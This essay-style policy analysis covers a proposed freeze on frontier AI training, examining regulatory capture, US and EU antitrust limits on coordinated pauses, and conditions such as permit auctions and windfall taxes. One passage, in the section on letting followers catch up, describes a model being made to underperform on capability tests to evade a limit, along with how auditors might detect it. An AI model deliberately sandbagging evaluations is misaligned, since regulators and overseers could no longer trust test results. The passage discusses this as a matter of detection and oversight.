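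Mittal grew up in India while it was dismantling the License Raj, the system of permits and quotas set up after independence, partly to restrain big business. He writes that large companies hired lawyers, made friends in government and survived, while rules meant to protect small producers kept them small. The comparison is a useful warning about permits that last for decades, but it fits a one-year freeze on a few kinds of model less well, unless the government keeps renewing the freeze.

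Mittal's complaint about the missing definition is a good one, since a follower would do far better under a ceiling than under a stop order. But he favors guardrails for "the largest frontier models". Someone would have to define those too, and the government would presumably ask the same companies for help. The first two premises therefore apply to almost any rule on frontier AI, including the one he prefers.

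### Who would write the definitions?

Leading firms already help write AI laws, and Anthropic has drafted a federal bill. Karpf objects to this even though he thinks Amodei's fears are genuine. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and believes Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. In a newsletter about his essay, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can never be aligned.

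Karpf's best example is Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Karpf says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from Anthropic's own backers. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Amodei had compared it to bank supervision, but bank supervisors can call on the government to impose heavy fines.

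This is a strong case against voluntary oversight but a weaker one against a legal duty to admit evaluators, which Amodei also wants. A law wouldn't close the pay gap by itself, though. Karpf's answer is tougher government enforcement. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise thinks AI needs regulation but Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

One reply is that leading firms aren't the only ones who want a slowdown, so others could write the rules. Many of the experts and public figures who called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025 don't work for AI companies. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out in 2023 that even challengers were asking governments to intervene. Some employees have also gone further than their employers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the people building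 AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Trent, who reports both statements, regards Anthropic's talk of extinction as marketing, but that doesn't easily explain why a researcher would resign.

This reply is a good answer to the claim that executives invented the danger to sell regulation. It is a weaker answer to the concern that companies would influence how the rules are drafted, because outside scientists usually can't see unreleased models or training methods, and many employees who can see them own shares in the company. Yandle's theory also assumes that the Baptists are sincere, which is part of what makes them useful to the bootleggers.

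Another reply is that AI companies mostly use their influence to weaken rules. OpenAI's lobbying against several state bills fits this description. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts, who worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some policy goals too heavily. Fifteen of them mentioned companies' power to decide which issues politicians discuss. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* counted 249 cases of corporate influence in 100 articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI law and three international AI summits. The count can't establish how much this influence changed the rules or which companies gained.

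Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, go further, arguing that companies' own safety techniques can give them influence over the law. A company that runs its own safety tests can tell lawmakers that it already has the problem under control.

The evidence of lobbying counts against the idea that leading firms generally want strict rules, since a freeze they blocked altogether couldn't protect them from competitors. But it also confirms that they have the influence critics worry about. A leading firm could support a freeze in public, then weaken the parts that would bind it but not those that would bind its rivals.

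Opponents of a freeze have interests too. A LessWrong page, *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, describes companies that allege regulatory capture to block regulation they dislike. Chip makers and investors in challengers would have reason to do this. Their allegation might still be true, but lawmakers should check it as carefully as they check a leading firm's warnings.

### Would the rule shield the leaders?

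Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that compulsory testing, complex compliance rules and limits on open models would protect Anthropic from competition. As an analogy, he imagines brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that generics never reach the market. Anthropic could afford a large compliance staff, he writes, but "a ten-person start-up cannot".

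Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made a similar case in 2025, after Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The article warns that such regulation could keep out new companies, protect the profits of existing ones and give them less reason to innovate. But Amodei was asking for a national transparency standard, with state laws filling the gap until one existed. An expert from the libertarian Cato Institute, whom the article quotes against Amodei on other points, called national transparency rules "absolutely the way to go". A duty to publish safety plans would be a much smaller barrier to competitors than the headline implies, and possibly a smaller one than a patchwork of 50 state laws.

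Most current proposals would exempt Miller's ten-person startup, because they cover only the largest developers or the most capable models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposed applying the law to large AI developers instead of particular models. The exemption answers the objection for the many small companies that build applications on other firms' models.

A fixed threshold helps a company less if it is trying to build its own frontier model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warned that such a threshold would eventually cover smaller firms that might be unable to comply, because today's frontier soon becomes ordinary. A threshold based on company size avoids some of this problem, but lawmakers would still have to decide what happens when an exempt company approaches the frontier. Letting it keep training would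 allow it to overtake the leaders, while making it stop would protect them from the few rivals that could threaten them.

The best reply on this point is that a ceiling would remove much of the leaders' advantage. In the earlier example, a ceiling cut a three-month lead to an average of about eleven days over a year. Few firms would choose that as a way to suppress competition. A ceiling still stops anyone from overtaking the leader, and the leader keeps its customers and chips, but not every freeze shields leading firms from followers.

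A stop order, by contrast, preserves the lead by design. Even a ceiling could have nearly the same effect if its details favored the leaders. If followers needed a permit for each large training run, and each permit took four months, a follower that could otherwise catch up in three months would have to wait four before starting. Lawmakers who want the benefits of a ceiling would therefore have to examine the permit rules as closely as the ceiling itself.

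### When a self-interested supporter is right

Leading firms may profit from a freeze and still be right that frontier AI is dangerous, just as smoke alarm makers profit from laws requiring alarms and are right that fires are dangerous. Lawfare advised policymakers to consider Amodei's views but remain skeptical because he has a large financial stake. That stake is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it.

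A good rule can also help large firms and hurt small ones. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 tried to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman counts the loss of competition as a harm, even when a rule does more good than harm overall.

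Salop and Scheffman also treat the leader's profit, the harm to rivals and the harm to consumers as separate questions. Their measure of overall welfare adds up the gains of consumers and companies in the market but leaves out the harm a dangerous product might do to people outside it, so a safety rule could fail their test and still be worthwhile.

Suppose a one-year stop order would cost society $200 billion through weaker competition and delayed products, and would make the leading firms $30 billion richer. Suppose also that it would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. If it reduced that chance by three percentage points, the expected benefit would be $300 billion and the order would be worth its cost. If it reduced the chance by only one point, the benefit would be $100 billion and the order would do more harm than good. The leading firms would make the same $30 billion in both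 cases. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.)

The fourth premise therefore needs a separate argument about how dangerous frontier AI is and how much a freeze would help. Mittal offers part of one, since he expects Chinese labs to keep improving while American labs wait. His point bears on whether a freeze would work, and it would matter just as much if no American company stood to gain from the freeze.

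### Bad faith, profit and bad rules

Critics often argue that AI companies are insincere, that a rule would therefore enrich them, and that the rule is therefore bad, but each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The companies don't believe their own warnings | Private messages that contradict their public statements, or secret lobbying against rules they publicly support | They would profit from a freeze |
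| A freeze would enrich them | Wording that binds rivals more tightly, or a rise in the leaders' profits or share prices that other news can't explain | They support a freeze |
| The freeze is a bad rule | Estimates that its costs exceed the reduction in risk, or a cheaper rule that would be equally safe | They are insincere or would profit |

The evidence on sincerity is mixed. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, and a company that thought the danger was imaginary would have little reason to do that. But Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause alone and circulated a bill weaker than Amodei's own proposals. People can believe in a danger and still prefer responses that suit their company, so such decisions cannot settle the question for either side.

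Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, so a freeze could now produce better evidence of its effect on profits. If the government unexpectedly announced a binding freeze, economists could compare the change in Anthropic's share price with those of its listed rivals. A rise would suggest that investors expected the company to gain. It wouldn't prove that Anthropic had shaped the rule, because a company can profit from a rule it had no part in writing.

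Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people often mistake a plausible story of capture for proof. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to become useful to the railroads. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof that the railroads controlled the commission, but it shows only that one lawyer predicted it. A leaked email in which an AI executive hoped that a freeze would hurt rivals would likewise justify investigating capture but wouldn't prove it.

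Capture is also hard to identify from results alone. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in the same book, notes that a rule may match an industry's wishes because the industry and the public want the same thing. Comparing drafts would be more informative. If an early version of a freeze let followers train up to the leaders' level, and the final version dropped that permission after the leaders objected, critics would have good evidence that lobbying had changed the rule. They would still have to show that the safety reasons for the change were weak.

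Moss and Carpenter stress in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that capture varies in degree and kind. A leading firm might shape one exemption in a freeze without controlling the whole rule, and lawmakers could then rewrite that exemption. Moss and Carpenter observe that, too often, people who allege capture want to abolish a rule that the government could repair.

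## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to stop

AI companies wouldn't need a government rule if they could agree among themselves to stop training. In the United States, though, such an agreement might be illegal even if every company signed it to protect the public, because competitors who agree to hold back their products are acting like a cartel.

In the earlier example of two companies that each spent $6 billion a year on training, both made much more money if both stopped, while their customers paid the same prices for models that no longer improved. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements, and it covers technology as well as prices. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting they had done so.

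### When a court will listen to reasons

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement seriously harms competition, usually by proving that the companies have market power. The companies can answer that the agreement also helps competition, perhaps by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit.

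A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without asking why the companies made them. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output usually fall into this group. In a coordinated pause, rivals would promise one another not to build or sell anything new for a while, so Felstead thinks a court might treat it as a limit on output. The companies would then lose even if they could prove that their next models were dangerous.

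A court might hesitate to apply such a blunt rule to such an unusual agreement, especially since existing models would stay on sale and the companies could serve more customers with the chips no longer used for training. But the companies could also lose under the rule of reason. According to Menlo Ventures' 2026 figures, Anthropic (55%), OpenAI (31%) and Google (9%) together receive 95% of what businesses spend on direct access to models, so a plaintiff would have little trouble showing market power. The companies would then have to name a benefit to competition, and public safety may not count as one.

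A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit collects three times its damages, so if a pause cost customers $500 million, the companies would owe $1.5 billion. The Justice Department can also prosecute cartels as crimes, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to, as Felstead points out, so a sympathetic president couldn't promise the companies that they were safe.

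### Three versions of a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) contains the most developed plan for a pause among companies. Under this plan, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models once they learn of the failure. Work resumes when the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead ranks several versions of the scheme by legal risk.

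Suppose company A finds that its new model gives useful help with making a virus. The legally safest course is for A and its rival B to each decide independently whether to pause, even if the public is pressing them to do so. A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and a company doesn't make one just by following a rival's example.

Companies have to be careful about what they offer in public. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with analysts to describe the terms on which it would end a price war. The FTC called this an invitation to collude. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic was writing about safety and wanted governments involved,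 but a company's lawyers would probably notice the similarity.

Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that customers filed an antitrust suit soon after Amodei's September essay. The suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paid subscribers. To win, the plaintiffs will need evidence of an actual agreement. Altman's post saying he agreed with Amodei about pacing looks more like an opinion than evidence of one.

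In a riskier version of the scheme, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and tells developers when to pause. The developers sign nothing with each other, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work. Felstead thinks this would function much like a restraint they had agreed on directly. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that Apple had organized a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, even though each publisher had a separate contract with Apple.

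A formal agreement in which A and B promise each other to pause is the version most likely to be illegal per se, but also the most likely to work.

As in the two-company example, each company would do better by breaking its promise, so a lasting pause needs inspectors to catch cheating and penalties large enough to deter it. Cartels have the same problem. Stigler argued in 1964 that they tend to break down when members can secretly undercut one another. A written schedule of inspections and fines would solve this for an AI pause, but it would also give a plaintiff proof of the agreement and its terms. The companies might also be unable to collect the fines, since courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts.

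Inspection creates a separate problem if it reveals one company's training plans to another, because sharing such plans can itself reduce competition. An outside evaluator can check the plans without passing them to rivals. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment to pacing, and a company can admit them without making an agreement with its rivals.

### Safety as a defense

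The Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade engineers to compete for work on price, and the society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous designs. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. It added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

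AI companies would have to make an uncomfortably similar argument. They say they need to coordinate because competition pushes each of them to move faster than is safe.

Felstead suggests that a court might still distinguish AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. The second reason isn't very convincing, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The difference in scale is real, but the Court's reasoning didn't depend on how many people a product might kill.

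The companies might do better to argue that the agreement helps competition. If customers can't judge a model's safety themselves, a shared test might make them more willing to buy from any company that passed it, including a small one. This argument fits a pause on models that have failed a test, but it would be hard to use for a rule that stopped everyone for a year, because a company with a safe model would have to stop too.

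### The request for an exemption

In 2023, Anthropic asked regulators only for guidance on what safety cooperation the existing law allowed. But in December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors. Just Security, a national security law site, says the absence of these guidelines has made companies less certain about AI safety work. On February 23, 2026, the two agencies asked for public comments on new guidance, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. Felstead reports that several commenters asked for protection for safety cooperation among AI labs.

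Some senators had wanted to go further, and earlier in 2026 they secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). No such exemption appears to have become law.

In a September essay, Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, described this as a request for an exemption from the usual ban on competitors working together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A narrow exemption might cover only shared test results, for example, while a broad one could let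 the companies decide together when the next generation of models arrives.

The answers were mostly hostile. On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He thought the companies were asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers.

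Two Republican senators rejected the idea the same day, according to a *Politico* report that Mark (2026) reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Josh Hawley said he would never let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told AI executives that if they were about to destroy the world, they should just stop. Any one company could lawfully stop alone, but Anthropic and Felstead think this would mostly change who was in front.

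The "moat-digging" in Law360's headline is the Trump administration's description of the request. The Justice Department doesn't appear to have published a separate position.

Ferguson had good reason to look at the two requests together. A private agreement binds only the companies that sign it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped for a year under an exemption alone, a follower outside the agreement could overtake them. If licensing rules also held back everyone else, the leaders could stop together with little fear of being overtaken.

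Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington provides better leadership. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, is more sympathetic to cooperation but also doubts that companies need a waiver for most of it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that several existing legal routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

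Companies already cooperate in some ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones that were already public. An earlier Lawfare article by Felstead suggested they may have set this limit because they feared attention from regulators. Joint testing is much easier to defend than a joint stop, however. A company can ask the Justice Department or the FTC in advance whether it would object to a plan, but an answer often takes months, according to Just Security.

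The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts, whom it quotes anonymously. Nearly all opposed a special exemption from Congress, and many wanted guidance from the agencies instead. One noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all.

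Guidance tells companies what federal agencies are likely to do, but unlike an exemption, it wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. A company would want more protection than that before joining a pause that might cost customers hundreds of millions of dollars.

A president's approval would not be enough to make an agreement to stop lawful, either. On September 29, AI leaders went to the White House and signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. Trump called it "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). If the companies used it to arrange a slowdown, they could still face a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials knew of it and tacitly approved. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before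 Ferguson, dismissed the White House agreement and asked Congress to legislate.

### European law

Companies that sell in Europe would need to satisfy EU law too. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit technical development. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

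EU law gives companies a clearer way to defend a useful agreement. They must show that it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. About two decades before the diesel case, the Commission let manufacturers of most of Europe's washing machines agree to stop making the least efficient ones, partly because this would reduce pollution. AI companies could cite that decision, but they would have to explain how an agreement to stop training promotes technical progress.

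### A stop required by law

Another version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme would have a law require developers to run the tests and to pause when a model fails. Section 1 punishes agreements, and a company that obeys a legal order hasn't made one with its rivals. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, although he thought in June that Congress was unlikely to pass one soon.

Companies may even campaign together for such a law. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled on a publicity campaign that railroads had run for laws that would hurt truckers. It held that the Sherman Act didn't forbid competitors to seek legislation together, even if their purpose was to harm a rival industry. Leading AI firms could therefore lobby jointly for a stop order that they couldn't lawfully arrange among themselves.

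The law would have to require the stop, though. If it only invited companies to meet and choose their own limits, they would still be making an agreement and would need an exemption. For the same reason, the standards body Hassabis proposed, which could coordinate a slowdown among the labs, would probably need clear authority from Congress.

A law does much less to reduce the windfall, the profit that leading firms gain because a rule restrains their rivals. In the two-company example, each company's profit rises by the same amount whether a contract or a law stops the training. A law may even suit the leaders better, because the government pays for the inspectors and punishes cheating, and the law also binds followers and new entrants that would never have signed a private agreement.

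After Congress banned cigarette commercials, the cigarette companies no longer needed the antitrust protection they had asked for, and their profit margins rose. AI companies could likewise profit from a government order to stop training without breaking any law, though lawmakers could attach conditions that reduced the gain.

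## Rules that would limit the gain to leading firms

Lawmakers could attach conditions to a freeze that reduce leading firms' gain. They could let challengers train more than leaders, restrict what leaders do with their profits and customers while training stops, or change who makes the decisions. All of these rules have drawbacks, and some would make the freeze less safe.

### Exempting small developers

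Existing law on frontier AI already places lighter duties on small companies. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In Congress, the July version of the FRONTIER Act varied its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such rules reduce the advantage big companies get from spreading legal and testing costs over many customers.

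Revenue is a poor test for deciding which companies a freeze should cover. If a freeze exempted every company with less than $500 million in revenue, a well-funded newcomer such as Safe Superintelligence could legally train a better model than OpenAI's while OpenAI had to stop. A safer exemption would excuse small companies from fees, audits and paperwork but hold every company to the same limit on capability.

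Lawmakers could exempt training runs below a certain amount of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls such thresholds imperfect but among the best ways currently available to identify potentially high-risk models. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold as training methods improved.

Companies could also split up a model's training. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, a company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ and hand it to a sister company for another 9 × 10²⁴. To prevent this, the law could count all operations used to train a model, whoever ran them, and treat companies under common control as one. Distillation would be harder to catch, because a small developer can copy much of a stronger model's ability with few operations of its own. Some exempt models would therefore be more dangerous than one would expect from their operation counts.

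### Letting followers catch up

A catch-up allowance would let followers train up to the level the leader had reached when the freeze began, making the stop order close to a ceiling.

Under such a scheme, the regulator would first test the leader's best model, partly with secret questions. A follower would have to show it could protect its model's weights as well as the leader did. It would then train in stages, submit the model for testing after each one, and stop slightly short of the leader's level. It would need that margin because training sometimes produces a more capable model than the developer expected. Lifland and colleagues think companies need explicit plans for that possibility.

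Followers could catch up in several ways, some riskier than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that labs with less computing power can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. Only inventing better methods gives them a real chance of overtaking. A cautious regulator might therefore encourage distillation during a freeze, perhaps by requiring the leader to sell its model's outputs for that purpose. This would still do lasting harm to the leader's position, because a company that has caught up can overtake more easily later.

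A follower could evade the limit by making its model do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's research records. A leader could also cheat by moving its researchers into a supposedly independent follower, so the regulator would have to check who owned, funded and staffed each applicant.

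### Selling the right to train

A complete freeze would leave no training permits to sell. But if a government limited the number of large training runs, or their total compute, permission to train would become valuable. If it gave permits away based on past compute use, most would go to the leading firms, much as free carbon permits went to Europe's existing power companies.

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap on the total compute for high-stakes training runs, with tradable permits that the government would auction. There is a precedent in radio, where the FCC gave away its early television licences, but in the 1990s governments began to auction parts of the spectrum that they had previously allocated themselves. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) calls the economist Paul Milgrom, who won a Nobel Prize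 for work on auction design, the godfather of these auctions.

Suppose the government allows three large training runs in a year and four firms each want one. A permit is worth $5 billion to firm A, $4 billion to B, $3 billion to C and $2 billion to D. If the government gives the permits to A, B and C, they receive $12 billion of value for free. If it sells them at the highest losing bid, each winner pays D's bid of $2 billion. The government collects $6 billion, and the winners keep the other $6 billion of value.

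Under this pricing rule, firms have little reason to hide what a permit is worth to them. Firm A would pay $2 billion whether it bid $5 billion or $3 billion, so a lower bid would only increase its risk of losing.

The auction gives the public half of the windfall, but the same three firms train models. Firm D, which may be a new entrant, still gets nothing.

Bidders could collude. If A, B and C paid D $1 billion to stay away, the highest losing bid would fall to zero and they would save $5 billion between them. A minimum price of $1.5 billion would remove most of that saving. A might also buy a second permit to keep it from a rival. The government could limit each firm to one permit, but then it would have to restrict resale, and Christoph wants trading so that permits reach whoever values them most. With only four buyers, though, a firm may value a permit most because it wants to keep the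 others out.

An auction leaves the number of training runs unchanged, so it doesn't increase the number of dangerous models. But a company that has just spent $2 billion on a permit has less money for safety work and more reason to hurry. Christoph would address this by weighting permits by risk. For example, a run of 100 units of compute might need permits for 80 units if evaluators judged the developer's safeguards strong, and 150 if they judged them weak. This rewards safety, but it would also tend to favor leading firms, which have larger safety teams.

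Christoph acknowledges that developers might split training runs to stay below the threshold, and suggests random audits with escalating penalties. If a company could save $2 billion by cheating and had a 25% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion for cheating to lose money on average.

### Reserving a permit for a new entrant

To let D train, the government could reserve one permit for firms without a frontier model and auction the other two. C would then be the highest losing bidder in the main auction, so A and B would each pay $3 billion. If D paid a fixed price of $1 billion, the results would compare as follows.

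| How the government allocates three permits | Firms that train | Government revenue | Value left to permit holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to the three firms that value them most | A, B, C | $0 | $12 billion |
| Auction of all three | A, B, C | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Auction of two, with one reserved for D at $1 billion | A, B, D | $7 billion | $4 billion |

In this example, the reservation even raises revenue, because A, B and C compete for fewer permits. But the two leading firms, A and B, keep their permits, while C, which may be a follower close to the frontier, is replaced by a firm that values the permit less. To give A or B a new rival without losing C, lawmakers would have to allow a fourth training run, which would weaken the cap.

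Such preferences have gone wrong in American radio spectrum auctions. In 1996, the FCC reserved a block of mobile phone licences for smaller companies. NextWave won many of them with bids of about $4.7 billion, couldn't pay and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The dispute over its licences lasted until 2003. In a later auction, two small bidders claimed $3.3 billion of small-business discounts. The FCC refused the discounts in 2015 because it found that Dish Network, a large company, effectively controlled both bidders.

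An AI regulator could ask for payment in advance and check for hidden control. It would also have to decide whether a newcomer could guard a dangerous model as effectively as companies that had done so for years.

### An end date

A freeze can last much longer than lawmakers intend, as the television freeze did. They could make it end after twelve months unless they voted to renew it. This would limit how long a leading firm was protected, and customers would be less willing to sign three-year contracts if they knew better models might arrive in a year. Fixed terms have already appeared in AI bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would have overridden state laws for three years.

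The danger is that the freeze ends before the safety work does. Lifland and colleagues see a pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of several frontier AI bills now before Congress. It would let officials limit how fast companies' capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it together with a twelve-month freeze, training would resume six months before most of the new rules applied.

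Competition from China might limit how long an American freeze could last. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because it would have less to copy.

Lawmakers could also set in advance the conditions for ending a freeze. If they required the leading firms to finish some piece of safety research first, those firms could prolong the freeze by working slowly. They would do better to choose conditions that the government could meet itself, such as having trained evaluators and working tests. Each company could then resume training once it met a published security standard, and a company that failed would delay only itself.

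Leading firms could still lobby for renewal. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set several surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but kept renewing some of them until 2020. Firms could also spend the freeze collecting data and chips for an enormous training run as soon as it ended. A ceiling on the size of training runs that rose in small steps would make that preparation less useful and give evaluators time to examine each new generation of models.

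### Taxing the extra profit

Governments have often taxed profits that companies made because of unusual circumstances. During the Second World War, the United States taxed profits above a company's normal level at up to 95%. In 2022, the EU agreed on a tax of at least 33% on fossil fuel companies' profits that were more than 20% above their recent average. A government could tax AI companies the same way during a freeze, using each company's profit before the freeze as the baseline.

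In the two-company example, a freeze raised each company's annual profit from $4 billion to $10 billion. A 50% tax on the increase would take $3 billion and leave each company with $7 billion, so both would still prefer the freeze. At 90%, each would keep $4.6 billion and have little financial reason to ask for a freeze or to prolong one. The higher rate would address the concerns of some critics who suspect regulatory capture, but the companies might then oppose a freeze they would otherwise have supported.

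Real AI companies would be harder to tax. By the earlier estimate, a freeze would have saved OpenAI nearly $7 billion in a quarter, but it would have owed no tax because it still wouldn't have made a profit. Anthropic is growing so fast that its profits might well rise above any baseline even without a freeze, and a tax office couldn't easily tell how much of the increase came from the freeze.

Companies could also spend their extra profit before the tax was due. If a leader spent it on chips for use after the freeze, it would pay less tax and restart with a larger advantage, which would be bad for both competition and safety. The government could disallow deductions for those purchases. It could allow deductions for safety research, but companies would then have a reason to call ordinary research safety work. Lifland and colleagues suggest a way to handle the same problem under a different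 rule, one that reserves a share of each company's compute for safety. Each company would have to publish the results and most of the code, so any improvement in capabilities would also help its competitors.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a voluntary alternative in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Before knowing whether it would succeed, a company would make a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI for the benefit of humanity. Companies might agree because they would owe nothing unless they made such profits.

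The clause measures profits against world economic output, so it would probably miss the gains from a freeze. A threshold of 1% of world output would require annual profits of well over $1 trillion. A government could require any firm that wanted a training permit to make a similar promise with a much lower threshold. The promise would have to cover the whole group, because the firm might otherwise move its profits into a subsidiary that hadn't signed.

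### Equal access for companies that build on the models

A tax wouldn't stop a leading firm from mistreating the startups that depend on its models. Ramzanali and Wheeler propose banning model providers from unfair discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. Their proposal would also bar providers from cutting off a customer for competing with them elsewhere, or using its data to build copies of its products. American governments imposed similar duties on railroads, then on telegraph and telephone companies. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids large platforms from favoring their own products, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

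This rule would matter most under a stop order, when a startup has few other suppliers. But a leader could comply with it and still undercut customers that compete with it. Suppose a model costs $40 a month to run for one user, and the leader charges every coding company $100, including its own coding division. The leader sells its coding product for $110. An independent company that spends another $20 on its own software and staff has costs of $120, so it can't match that price without losing money. The leader's coding division also spends $20 and records a loss, but the leader as a whole spends only $60 and makes $50 on each user. A regulator would have to check whether the leader's coding product could cover its costs on the terms the leader offers everyone else.

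Equal access would also make it harder to shut out dangerous customers. A provider needs to act within minutes when an account seems to belong to a criminal, and it can't always prove its suspicion first. But a provider that can cut off accounts without proof could also do this to a competitor and claim a security reason. The law could let providers cut off any customer immediately but require them to justify each case to the regulator within a few days.

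Governments have sometimes gone further and forced a dominant company to share its technology. A 1956 antitrust settlement required AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents for free. Corrigan cites research that found a 15% increase in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications. If a government made leading AI firms share their training methods, followers would catch up quickly, and so would anyone else who obtained the documents. Requiring leaders to share safety tools, such as filters and monitoring software, would be much less risky and would help challengers meet the rules.

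### Portable user data

Customers could leave a leading firm more easily if they could take their stored conversations, files and instructions with them. European law already gives people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided to a company. A freeze law could extend this right to business customers and to the notes a chatbot keeps about a user. Companies could evade the rule by exporting data in a format that no rival's product could use, so a regulator would have to specify the format.

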